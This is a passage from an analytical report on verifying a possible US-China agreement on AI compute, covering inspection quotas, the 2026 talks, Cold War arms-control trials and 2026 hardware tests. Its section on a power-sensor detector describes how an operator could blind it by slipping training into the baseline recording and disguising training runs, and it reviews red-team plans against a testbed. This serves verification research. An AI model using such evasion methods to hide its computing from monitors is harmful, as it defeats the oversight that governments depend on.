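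Daley's cycle is plausible but not inevitable. Before the INF Treaty, Soviet acceptance of inspections led American officials to look harder at what Soviet inspectors would see and to reduce their own demands. According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders had concluded that their generals resisted inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Both governments reassessed the danger of being inspected and accepted that some cheating might go undetected. A government can stop the cycle this way if it is strong enough at home to defend accepting that risk.

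### Proof without disclosure

Another way to stop it would be to give the other side an answer without the information behind it. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a method in which one state runs an agreed program on its private data and the other receives only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, likewise argues that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Dong writes about the safety of AI products rather than arms control, but the technical principle is the same.

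*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a system for states that don't trust each other's hardware. Devices on the network cables would record traffic, and other computers would repeat the work to confirm that the operator had run what it declared. Each side would supply computers that it trusted. They would compare results and share them confidentially. If the system worked, a state could safely allow more access, though only at declared sites.

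Even very short reports can reveal a lot when combined. If 40 data centers each reported once a day whether they were above an agreed level of activity, the other side would receive 14,600 reports a year. It could use them to see when each site was busy and perhaps when a developer was preparing a new model. Less frequent reports would reveal less but give a cheater more time between reports.

Daley therefore wants monitoring systems to have what he calls "filterability", meaning that they should separate the compliance answer from everything else and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley notes that this does not establish filterability for a whole agreement in which a hostile state is looking for secrets. Privacy-preserving methods give good reason to expect less intrusive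 checks at declared sites, but not yet to expect the conflict between transparency and security to disappear.

### Equal visits, shares and chances

Suppose again that state A has 40 declared data centers and state B has 10, and that each may inspect 10 of the other's sites. If there is a violation at one declared site in each state, inspectors who choose sites at random and always recognize a violation have a 25 percent chance of finding it in A and a 100 percent chance in B.

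If each state instead opens half its sites, A receives 20 visits and B receives five. The chance of finding a single violating site is then 50 percent in both countries.

Inspecting an equal share of each country's sites does not always give an equal chance of finding a violation either. Suppose a forbidden training run needs 100,000 chips. Each of A's sites holds that many, while each of B's holds only 25,000, so A can do the run at one site but B needs four. Inspectors who visit half of A's sites have a 50 percent chance of finding the run. If they visit five of B's ten sites, they miss it only if all five are among the six not used for the run. That is true of 6 of the 252 possible choices, so they have a 98 percent chance of finding it.

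Inspectors who visited two of B's sites would have a 67 percent chance of finding a run spread over four of them. They would have to visit 27 of A's sites for a similar chance of finding a run held at just one.

| Rule | Visits to A | Visits to B | Chance of finding one violating site in A | Chance of finding one violating site in B | Chance of finding a run spread over four sites in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
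| Equal numbers | 10 | 10 | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Equal shares | 20 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| Equal chance of finding a 100,000-chip run | 27 | 2 | 68% | 20% | 67% |

For a limit on large training runs, the most relevant kind of equality is an equal chance of detecting a violation, because each state mainly wants to know whether it would catch the other. This is also the hardest kind to defend in public, since accepting 27 visits in return for two looks like a bad bargain. Instead of specifying unequal numbers of visits, negotiators could give both sides the same right, such as enough visits for a two-thirds chance of finding a run above the limit, and agree on a formula for calculating how many visits that requires.

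A formula would also adjust the number of visits as either country built more data centers. However, it would rely on the number of chips each state declared at each site, so a state could receive fewer visits by understating that number. None of the three rules would give inspectors any chance of finding an undeclared site.

### Whom each form of equality favors

The United States looks more like State A, since Epoch AI estimates that it has roughly seven times as much AI compute as China. If it also has more declared sites, equal numbers of visits would favor it, because most of its data centers would go uninspected in any given year. Inspecting an equal share of each country's sites would favor China, which would host fewer visits than it made. Equal chances of finding a large run would also favor China if its sites are smaller. These judgments could change if China's compute is spread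 over so many small sites that it has more sites to declare than the United States.

A country with few sites also reveals more of its total strength on each visit. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that China was ordering few American H200 chips as it tried to build its own, and that it was "probably many years behind". If Bessent is right, inspectors would see how much American export controls had hurt China. If Chinese chips are better than Washington believes, inspections could prompt tighter controls. Either result would give Beijing a reason for secrecy similar to Britain's in the 1930s.

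The leading country has other reasons to refuse. Daley notes that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would lose by warning its rival of each advance. Giving both sides' inspectors the same depth of access would also tend to favor the country that was behind, because its inspectors would have more to learn from the leader's methods. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their output, and China called the charge groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. American officials who believe the accusation are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors near the models.

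China might object even if it learned more from inspections. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns that Beijing could see an agreement on compute as a covert way to contain it. Kimmel compares this with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be trying to reach parity before it negotiates limits. A verified freeze at present levels would protect the American lead, while a verified maximum that was the same for both countries would require much larger cuts from the United States.

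Equal rights of entry, however, would probably give American officials more new information about buildings and chips than Chinese officials, because the United States is more open about them. American companies publicize many of their data centers, and local governments publish planning documents, so Chinese analysts can learn a good deal without inspections. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States saw its openness as a disadvantage during the Cold War, which led it to favor inspections more than the Soviet Union did. American companies do, however, closely protect their training methods.

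Inspection rules based on who owns a site could favor either country. A right to inspect only government-owned sites would expose more of China's AI industry than America's, just as the 1984 chemical weapons proposal would have exposed more of Soviet industry. Including private sites would be legally harder for the United States than for China. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so Congress would probably have to provide a warrant procedure for cases where owners refused entry.

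Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. This gives foreign inspectors no rights, but it suggests that companies' consent would be a smaller obstacle in China. The same state power could also make it easier to get companies to help hide a violation.

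Military use of shared data centers would be a problem for both countries. Coe and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as having comprehensive monitoring at civilian plants and none at military bases. That approach works less well if commercial and military customers use the same chips. Exempting every data center with some military work would favor the country that mixed military and commercial work more, and would give both countries a reason to mix them further. A narrower exemption for particular chips would leave most of the site open to inspection but show inspectors where the military work was.

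No form of equality favors one country in every respect, so negotiators have something to trade. For example, the United States could accept more visits than it made in return for full access to state-linked Chinese sites, and both countries could limit what inspectors learned about training methods. The exchange of inspection rights at Votkinsk and Magna suggests that governments may accept an uneven bargain if each gets something it wants and the formal rights match.

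### The talks of 2026

Official talks are still far from such a bargain. The two governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in 2024 but made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced a new dialogue as a formal result of the Beijing summit in May 2026, but the United States did not at first issue a matching statement.

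Both governments confirmed the dialogue in September, after a summit in Washington. They will use it to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

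An incident channel requires much less openness than inspection, because each government decides what to report. Even so, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thought whether it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

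Officials on both sides have described the broader relationship in similar words. On 28 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman spoke of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Bessent used the phrase "balance and reciprocity" on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these practices would not let either country check whether the other used them.

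According to Bessent, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be especially hard because inspectors would have to look inside military command systems, which hold some of both countries' most sensitive secrets.

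The next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report. The governments prepared it through their economic and trade channel, which Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead. This gives the dialogue senior attention, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington had tightened its chip controls and Beijing threatened to retaliate. China's summary of the summit nevertheless promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

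Researchers have gone further than their governments. On 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It proposes turning the aims of AI governance into concrete claims that the two countries could check, and discusses verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Data center inspections fit most naturally under infrastructure, while the cryptographic methods that Dong describes would help with proofs.

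Shih and colleagues present these approaches as complementary and want the two countries to develop them in ways both can trust. They don't claim that their mechanisms are ready. Some are more mature than others, and finding arrangements that both countries could accept would take further research, testing and work with authorities and industry. Their agreement is evidence that experts from both countries can discuss verification in the same terms, but it doesn't commit either government.

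Several other proposals would use the official dialogue. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use it to prepare verification measures. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri's topic would be easier to start with than inspection because each government could apply the rules to its own companies, but each would have to rely on the other's enforcement. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) prefers a modest approach called "AI safety in parallel".

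### Acceptance at home

Any inspection agreement would also need support inside each country. American officials have objected to international control of AI in general. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported. A bilateral treaty with strictly equal rights might avoid this objection, though Trump has also said he does not want to share the American technological lead with China.

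Some American companies might accept close inspection by American evaluators. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI laboratories with continuing access to training. He also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, so his support for domestic evaluators does not imply support for Chinese ones. Companies might therefore accept an agreement more readily if American evaluators did the detailed work and sent China only narrow results. China would then have to trust the American evaluators or repeat the checks on computers it trusted, as in Cankaya's design.

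The Straits Times reported in September that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but has objected to measures that could stop it from catching up. Kimmel describes Chinese leaders as hesitant to offer the transparency that traditional arms control depends on. If Washington could use inspections to improve its chip controls, that would confirm their suspicions. China might therefore demand a promise that neither side would use inspection findings to set export restrictions, but this would be hard to enforce because it concerns how officials use what they know. According to Kimmel, a 2015 US-Chinese agreement against commercial cyber theft failed partly for this reason, since neither government trusted the other to judge intent.

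Political crises could also interrupt inspections. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. The following year, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the Chinese military did not take a call from the American defense secretary on a crisis line. If inspections stopped in the same way, each side would lose the assurance they provided when it was most afraid of the other. Recorders that kept working without visits would help for a while, though either government could switch them off.

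New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarizes a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. The Soviet turn towards inspection under Gorbachev is consistent with this. The positions that Washington and Beijing hold in 2026 may therefore change, but designing a treaty that worked only under unusually willing leaders would be risky.

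### An international inspectorate

An international body could replace some of the inspections the two countries would otherwise make of each other. Coe and Vaynman argue that a third party could in principle avoid the trade-off between transparency and security altogether. It would receive whatever access it needed and report only whether each state was complying. It could also choose how many sites to visit in each country based on the chance of finding a violation, without having to balance one rival's visits against the other's.

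Both states would have to trust the inspection body, however. Either might fear that its inspectors would hide the other's cheating, or that the other's spies would infiltrate it. The second fear has a precedent, because the United States reportedly used the UN inspection commission in Iraq for its own intelligence work. Inspectors of AI compute would be at least as attractive a target for spies if they could see how the leading companies trained their models. The inspection body could reduce this danger by using methods that gave its staff little more than a yes-or-no answer about compliance.

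An international inspection body would depend on its members to find undeclared sites, since it would have no satellites or spies of its own. A state that shared evidence of such a site might reveal how it got the evidence, which would make the next violation harder to detect. If the state kept the evidence secret, the inspectors might never learn where to look. The United States and China would therefore still need their own intelligence, and the country with the better intelligence would have more influence over where the inspectors went.

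The two countries disagree about which body to use. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua, while the Trump administration rejects global governance. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) found the same disagreement in the two countries' policy statements before the 2026 talks. A UN inspectorate would suit China's stated position, but the United States would probably reject it. Mutual inspection would follow most earlier treaties between two states, but it would expose each country to its rival more than the other options would.

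Daley suggests a technical secretariat that the two countries would govern together. It would receive narrow records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request managed access if the two did not match. This seems to fit both governments' positions better than a UN agency or purely national teams would.

Joint control could let either government block visits to its own territory. MIRI's draft has the same weakness. The treaty could instead let an inspection go ahead unless both governments voted to stop it. Each government would then have to accept visits it opposed, but in return it could insist on visits to the other.

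## What can pilot inspections show before a treaty?

A pilot inspection is a trial visit or joint test held before or outside binding obligations, and what it can show depends largely on who takes part. In a technical test, engineers find out whether a device or method works. In a mock inspection, people from one country or a group of friendly countries act as both inspectors and hosts. In a reciprocal demonstration, each of two rivals lets the other take measurements on its territory. States that have signed a treaty can also apply its rules provisionally before it enters into force. Arms control offers examples of all four. The AI pilots of 2026 are technical tests, and no government is known to have let a rival try out an inspection in one of its data centers.

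### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 was a reciprocal demonstration by the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1974, the two countries had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but a dispute about verification held up its ratification. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes how specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to compare their measuring methods on real explosions.

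One method estimated the size of an explosion from distant seismic stations. The result depended on the rock at the test site, and even after careful calibration the uncertainty was about a factor of 1.3. A test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been from about 115 to 195 kilotons. The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which used a cable in a hole near the explosive. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the explosion's size. This method was more direct, but it required foreign technicians to work at the test site.

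Each country hosted one test. Soviet scientists, technicians and observers were in Nevada to measure the first on 17 August 1988, according to a statement by President Reagan (Reagan Library, 1988). Americans were present at the second, four weeks later near Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan.

Preparing a single measurement gave each side weeks of access to one of the other's most secret places. In June, the Los Angeles Times' *Two Nuclear Devices Exploded at Once* reported that 34 American technicians were already working at the Soviet site. Six of the Soviet scientists in Nevada had been there during three other American tests.

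On the day of the second test, Reagan said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use. The Reagan Library text calls it "our preferred method". The explosion had happened only hours earlier, so he was very unlikely to be relying on a joint analysis of it. His administration had favored the method since 1983 and had an interest in declaring success.

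New protocols, signed in June 1990, let each side measure the other's larger tests on site, as the United States had preferred, but also use seismic stations on the other's territory. The treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after it was signed. The experiment probably helped by giving negotiators procedures that both sides had already used. Gorbachev's wider acceptance of inspection, which had led to the INF Treaty a year before the experiment, probably mattered at least as much.

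The experiment also addressed an unusually simple question. Both sides knew where and when the explosion would happen and wanted to measure one number. An AI pilot would need a question almost as narrow, such as whether a particular cluster was used for any training during a particular week.

### Rehearsals at home

Governments preparing for the Chemical Weapons Convention rehearsed inspections on their own territory. Around 1990, Yugoslavia sent the Conference on Disarmament a report on a national trial inspection, and West Germany sent one on a second trial, which rehearsed a challenge inspection. On 5 June 1992, three months before negotiators finished the convention, Spain reported on its own trial challenge inspection, according to a later Conference list.

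By inspecting its own sites, a country can find out whether it could protect its secrets during a real inspection, which may be what its defense ministry cares about most. It learns little about whether a hostile inspector would believe what it shows. Britain practiced challenge inspections at its own military sites while the Chemical Weapons Convention was being negotiated, and that experience helped shape the treaty's rules on managed access. Since no member of the convention is publicly known to have requested a real challenge inspection, rehearsals are still the main evidence of how one would go.

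The same exercise would be easy to arrange for AI compute. A government could send a team from one of its own intelligence agencies, with no foreigners, into a military or commercial cluster, give the team only the access a treaty might allow, and ask what it had learned that it should not have. The results might show that leaks were smaller than officials feared, or that one measurement revealed too much.

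*Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig 2023) describes a more elaborate mock inspection, which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research staged in Switzerland on 8 March 2023. Under its imaginary treaty, states had to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the forces that would use them. The Swiss army provided a former air defense site, about 600 by 400 meters, with 32 hardened bunkers. Six inspectors, six hosts and six observers took part.

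The organizers borrowed their procedures from earlier treaties. The inspectors announced their visit two days ahead, named the site on the morning of the inspection and reached it about 90 minutes later. They walked the grounds to check the host's map, looked inside selected bunkers and used radiation detectors to confirm that certain containers held no nuclear weapon. Everyone knew in advance which site the inspectors would choose, and the hosts followed a script for when to refuse access.

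The exercise exposed a fault in the rules. Inspectors could enter the bunkers that the host had classified as able to store weapons, but they needed the host's permission to enter buildings it had classified as "auxiliary." When the host refused, they could only photograph the outside and record a complaint. Podvig concluded that inspectors should have the right to enter every building inside the perimeter, with the host covering anything sensitive. An AI agreement that let the host decide which rooms counted as computer halls could have the same fault.

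The organizers also asked six commercial satellite companies to watch the site between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival, but only two could provide suitable images in time. Clouds spoiled some of the images. A radar satellite detected what may have been a vehicle moving near an auxiliary building, whose label the inspectors later challenged. A government with its own satellites would do better, but a small international inspectorate that relied on commercial ones might see very little.

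No treaty existed at the time of the Menzingen exercise, so its main value was in improving a draft that other negotiators could use. The organizers also observed that inspections rarely uncover a violation directly, and that a host's refusal to cooperate or explain has usually been a more reliable sign of one. A scripted exercise cannot test this, because a host that refuses is only following instructions.

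### Trials during and after negotiations

Canada's trial flight over Hungary on 6 January 1990 tested whether observation flights were practical. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Open Skies' Inspection Takes Off* reported that a Canadian military transport plane left an airport near Budapest and flew a large, uneven figure-eight for three hours, at heights between 1,500 and 4,900 meters. The plane carried no surveillance equipment, so the observers looked out of the windows.

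The flight showed that two countries could arrange an overflight quickly and safely, which was useful to know a month before the Open Skies talks began in Ottawa. It did not address the Soviet Union's main objection, which was to opening its entire territory. Canada and Hungary both wanted the treaty, and Moscow held out for almost two more years. Hungary made a return flight over Canada on 16 January 1992, according to the Government of Canada (2010), and specialists used it to try out remote sensing equipment. The treaty was signed less than ten weeks later, so the flight could do more to confirm the sensor rules than to shape them.

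Members of the Treaty on Open Skies held joint trial flights during the almost ten years between its signature and its entry into force. In April 1997, a Ukrainian An-30 became the first military aircraft from a former Warsaw Pact country to fly over the United States under the treaty's trial flights, according to a history by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Trials held after signature test the actual rules with the actual parties. They come too late to help a government decide whether to sign, but the parties to an AI agreement could use them to find practical problems at a few sites before the full quotas applied.

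Seismologists ran the longest trials. In 1976, governments in the Geneva disarmament talks set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share data on earthquakes and possible nuclear tests. The group had reached its 29th session by around 1990, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, even though no negotiations on a complete test ban were under way. It held large trials in 1984 and 1991 and began another in 1995, in which stations in many countries sent readings to experimental data centers. Governments based the monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, completed in 1996, largely on this work.

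The group therefore influenced later rules more than any of the single demonstrations did, although this took 20 years. Its trials could continue when relations were bad because they exposed few secrets and required no political concessions. They also left out the hardest part of the old test-ban dispute, which was how many foreign inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor, since a seismic station can detect the tremor without an agreement on visits. AI researchers could likewise make progress on measuring devices for years without bringing governments closer to agreement on access. They would also have to keep replacing their results, because a new generation of chips arrives every year or two.

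### The AI tests of 2026

The most detailed published results come from a test on a single Nvidia H200 chip in a system hosted by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. The aim was to check, without looking at code or data, an operator's claim that the chip was only running a finished model or sitting idle.

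Kimpson first recorded the permitted work, then trained software to flag anything that looked different. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training that the operator had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of permitted work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

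This is a strong result for a cheap sensor that sits outside the chip. According to Kimpson, earlier detectors had learned from examples of training, which the new method doesn't need, and their detection rates fell as low as 43 percent against some disguises they had not seen. However, the test used a model with only 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the most advanced ones, and an operator that didn't adapt its disguises to the detector. False alarms could also be a problem. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor that gave one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to look for many alarms at once, so they might miss a small hidden job.

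The test also revealed a way to defeat the method. The recordings of permitted work come from the operator's own chips, so a dishonest operator can run some training while inspectors are recording. Kimpson added 18 five-second pieces of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, or a minute and a half of training in about half an hour of recordings. The software then missed one of the disguised training runs entirely. Alarms on permitted work did not increase, so they would not have warned inspectors. Testing the software on ordinary, undisguised training would not have exposed the fault either, because it still caught almost all of that training.

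Podvig's team also concluded that the most important lesson of Menzingen was to get the starting record right. That record consisted of old satellite images, site maps and background radiation readings. In both cases, inspectors could be most vulnerable on their first visit, while relations are still friendly.

Amodo is building a larger pilot. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a rack of H200s with recorders on the network cables. As in Cankaya's design, other computers would repeat some of the recorded work and compare the results, allowing for the small differences that chips normally produce. The announcement gives no results from the complete system. Wiping a rack's memory would help to show that no hidden work remained, but an early attempt reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched.

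*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, by the start-up Lucid Computing, describes a testbed focused on attacks. It has two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s, inside a government-funded research institute that uses its clusters for real work. The equipment is meant to support claims about where the chips are, how the operator is using them, and which model is loaded on them. The institute's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, will try to fake the power readings, swap components, smuggle data out through the network and tamper with the hardware.

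Lucid can't review the attack plan in advance, and the parties agreed to publish the results whether or not the system withstands the attacks. This is a better arrangement than the Reagan administration's, which announced the success of a method it had long promoted. Having the host carry out the attacks is also realistic, because under a treaty the host would be the party with both the hardware and a reason to cheat. Lucid's pass marks include estimating computing from power use to within 10 percent of H100 benchmarks and detecting any unauthorized move of the chips.

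The project is due to take 18 months and had no results at launch. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are not a frontier cluster, that nobody has solved scaling to 100,000, and that the system cannot detect undeclared chips. It calls the result "not a treaty-grade verification stack".

| Project | Hardware | Claim under test | Published results | Two rival states taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
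| Kimpson | One H200 | The chip does only declared work | Detected all 188 hidden episodes, but a corrupted starting record could blind it | No |
| Amodo | A rack of H200s | Recorded work matches a repeat of it | None for the whole system | No |
| Lucid Computing | 16 H100s | Location, use and loaded model | None at launch | No |

Other pieces are at an earlier stage. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, Lucid Computing offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results, but it does not guarantee them any AI chips. The design for fingerprinting all of a data center's traffic exists only on paper. A government could easily afford a demonstration device, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for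 a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts.

### Proposals for larger trials

A shortage of people and hardware may be holding back technical AI verification more than a lack of ideas. In August 2026, IFP wrote that barely 50 people worldwide work in the field, by some optimistic counts. An advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack more than $3 million. IFP therefore wants the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to lead a consortium with industry that would provide shared test hardware and eventually build a data center designed for verification. Intelligence agencies would test the data center's controls by trying to evade them.

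IFP also proposes a competition that would more closely resemble a trial audit between opponents. Teams from national AI institutes, companies or other organizations would each receive a cluster of under one megawatt, enough for roughly 800 H100s. They would make mock agreements about how to use their chips and could install monitoring devices on one another's clusters if both sides consented. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one.

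The prizes would correct a weakness of Menzingen, where nobody gained by fooling the inspectors. But a contest between an American and a British institute would not show how American and Chinese officials would behave in each other's buildings. IFP's separate proposal to prepare verification through the US-China dialogue could provide that evidence, but the official talks have so far concentrated on reporting incidents and exchanging test methods.

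Researchers have found some support in the Cold War record for joint work between rivals. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the Joint Verification Experiment as an example of cooperation during intense rivalry, and identifies verification research as one of the more suitable areas for cooperation on AI. Shih and colleagues also discuss joint development, which matters because a government may reject a device its rival designed, even if it works well.

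### A minimal reciprocal pilot

Based on these precedents, the United States and China could begin with an exchange in which each government offers one publicly funded civilian cluster of about 100 chips, with no military users. Both governments would claim that their cluster ran only finished models and did no training during an agreed week. Each side would send the same number of visitors for the same number of days, and they would draw lots to decide who hosted first.

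Visitors would bring current sensors in identical pairs. The host would pick one of each pair for use and take the other apart to check for hidden functions. Both teams would attend the recording of permitted work, and the visitors would supply the software for it, since Kimpson's result shows that even a small amount of hidden training could spoil the record. The visitors could enter every room within the agreed perimeter, but the host could cover equipment unrelated to the claim.

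The host would then be allowed to try to cheat. Before the week began, it would draw up a secret schedule of sessions with hidden training and publish a digital fingerprint of the schedule so that it could not secretly change the plan later. The visitors would say which sessions they thought contained training. The host would then reveal the schedule, and both governments would see how many sessions with hidden training the visitors had caught and how many honest sessions they had wrongly flagged.

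The number of hidden sessions would limit what the pilot could prove. If the true chance of detecting each session is *d*, the chance of catching all of *n* sessions is *dⁿ*. A perfect score therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, any detection rate below:

*d* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Catching five out of five cheating sessions would show only that the detection rate was at least 55 percent. Catching 20 out of 20 would raise this minimum to 86 percent, and it would take 59 out of 59 to reach 95 percent. The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent, so catching the same trick 59 times would prove much less than catching 59 independent attempts. A week would be long enough for 59 one-hour cheating sessions with plenty of honest ones in between.

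Recordings of the current would stay on site in a safe with two locks, one for each side. Only the visitors' verdicts, the times of the alarms and the final score would leave the building. The teams would destroy the recordings once both had signed the report. This would protect the host but prevent anyone from reanalyzing a disputed result. Both governments would receive the same report at the same time. They would agree on the pass mark and on publication before the first visit.

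If both clusters used Nvidia chips, the results would be easy to compare, but inspectors would learn little about Huawei's chips, which could matter more as China replaces foreign hardware. If China offered a Huawei cluster, it might reveal to visitors how well the chips worked and how much power they wasted. A sensible compromise would be to start with older chips whose performance both sides already knew.

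### What a pilot would leave untested

Governments would choose pilot sites they were comfortable showing, such as a research cluster with few customers, no military secrets and staff who probably want the experiment to succeed. Inspectors at a commercial data center with 100,000 chips would have to deal with constant repairs, changing workloads and the company's lawyers. Two clusters of 100 chips would amount to about one in 100,000 of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide, so even a completely successful pilot would give no assurance about sites that neither government had declared.

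Even if a pilot permits cheating, a state that planned to break a later treaty would have good reason to hold back its best method, which would make the measured detection rate too high. It might even use the pilot to learn which weaker methods the visiting inspectors could detect. Independent red teams could reduce this problem by attacking the same equipment, since they would not be planning a later violation and would have no such reason to hold back. This is one reason to run tests like Lucid's alongside any exchange between governments.

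Even at a small site, visitors might learn secrets such as how the host manages its clusters, who its best engineers are and how it responds to a technical surprise. The long preparations in Nevada and at Semipalatinsk suggest that the time visitors spend on site deserves as much attention as the data they take home. Using civilian sites would reduce the risk but would make the pilot less like the inspections that governments fear.

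A successful pilot could also become a substitute for an agreement. Leaders could announce that American and Chinese inspectors had visited each other's data centers, and the public might reasonably assume that the other data centers were being inspected too. The Joint Verification Experiment avoided this because it served a treaty with a fixed limit and an unresolved question about measurement. An AI pilot held before such a treaty exists would need to create some of the pressure to reach an agreement itself, for example by committing both governments to a date for a second round at larger sites that the inspectors would choose from a list.
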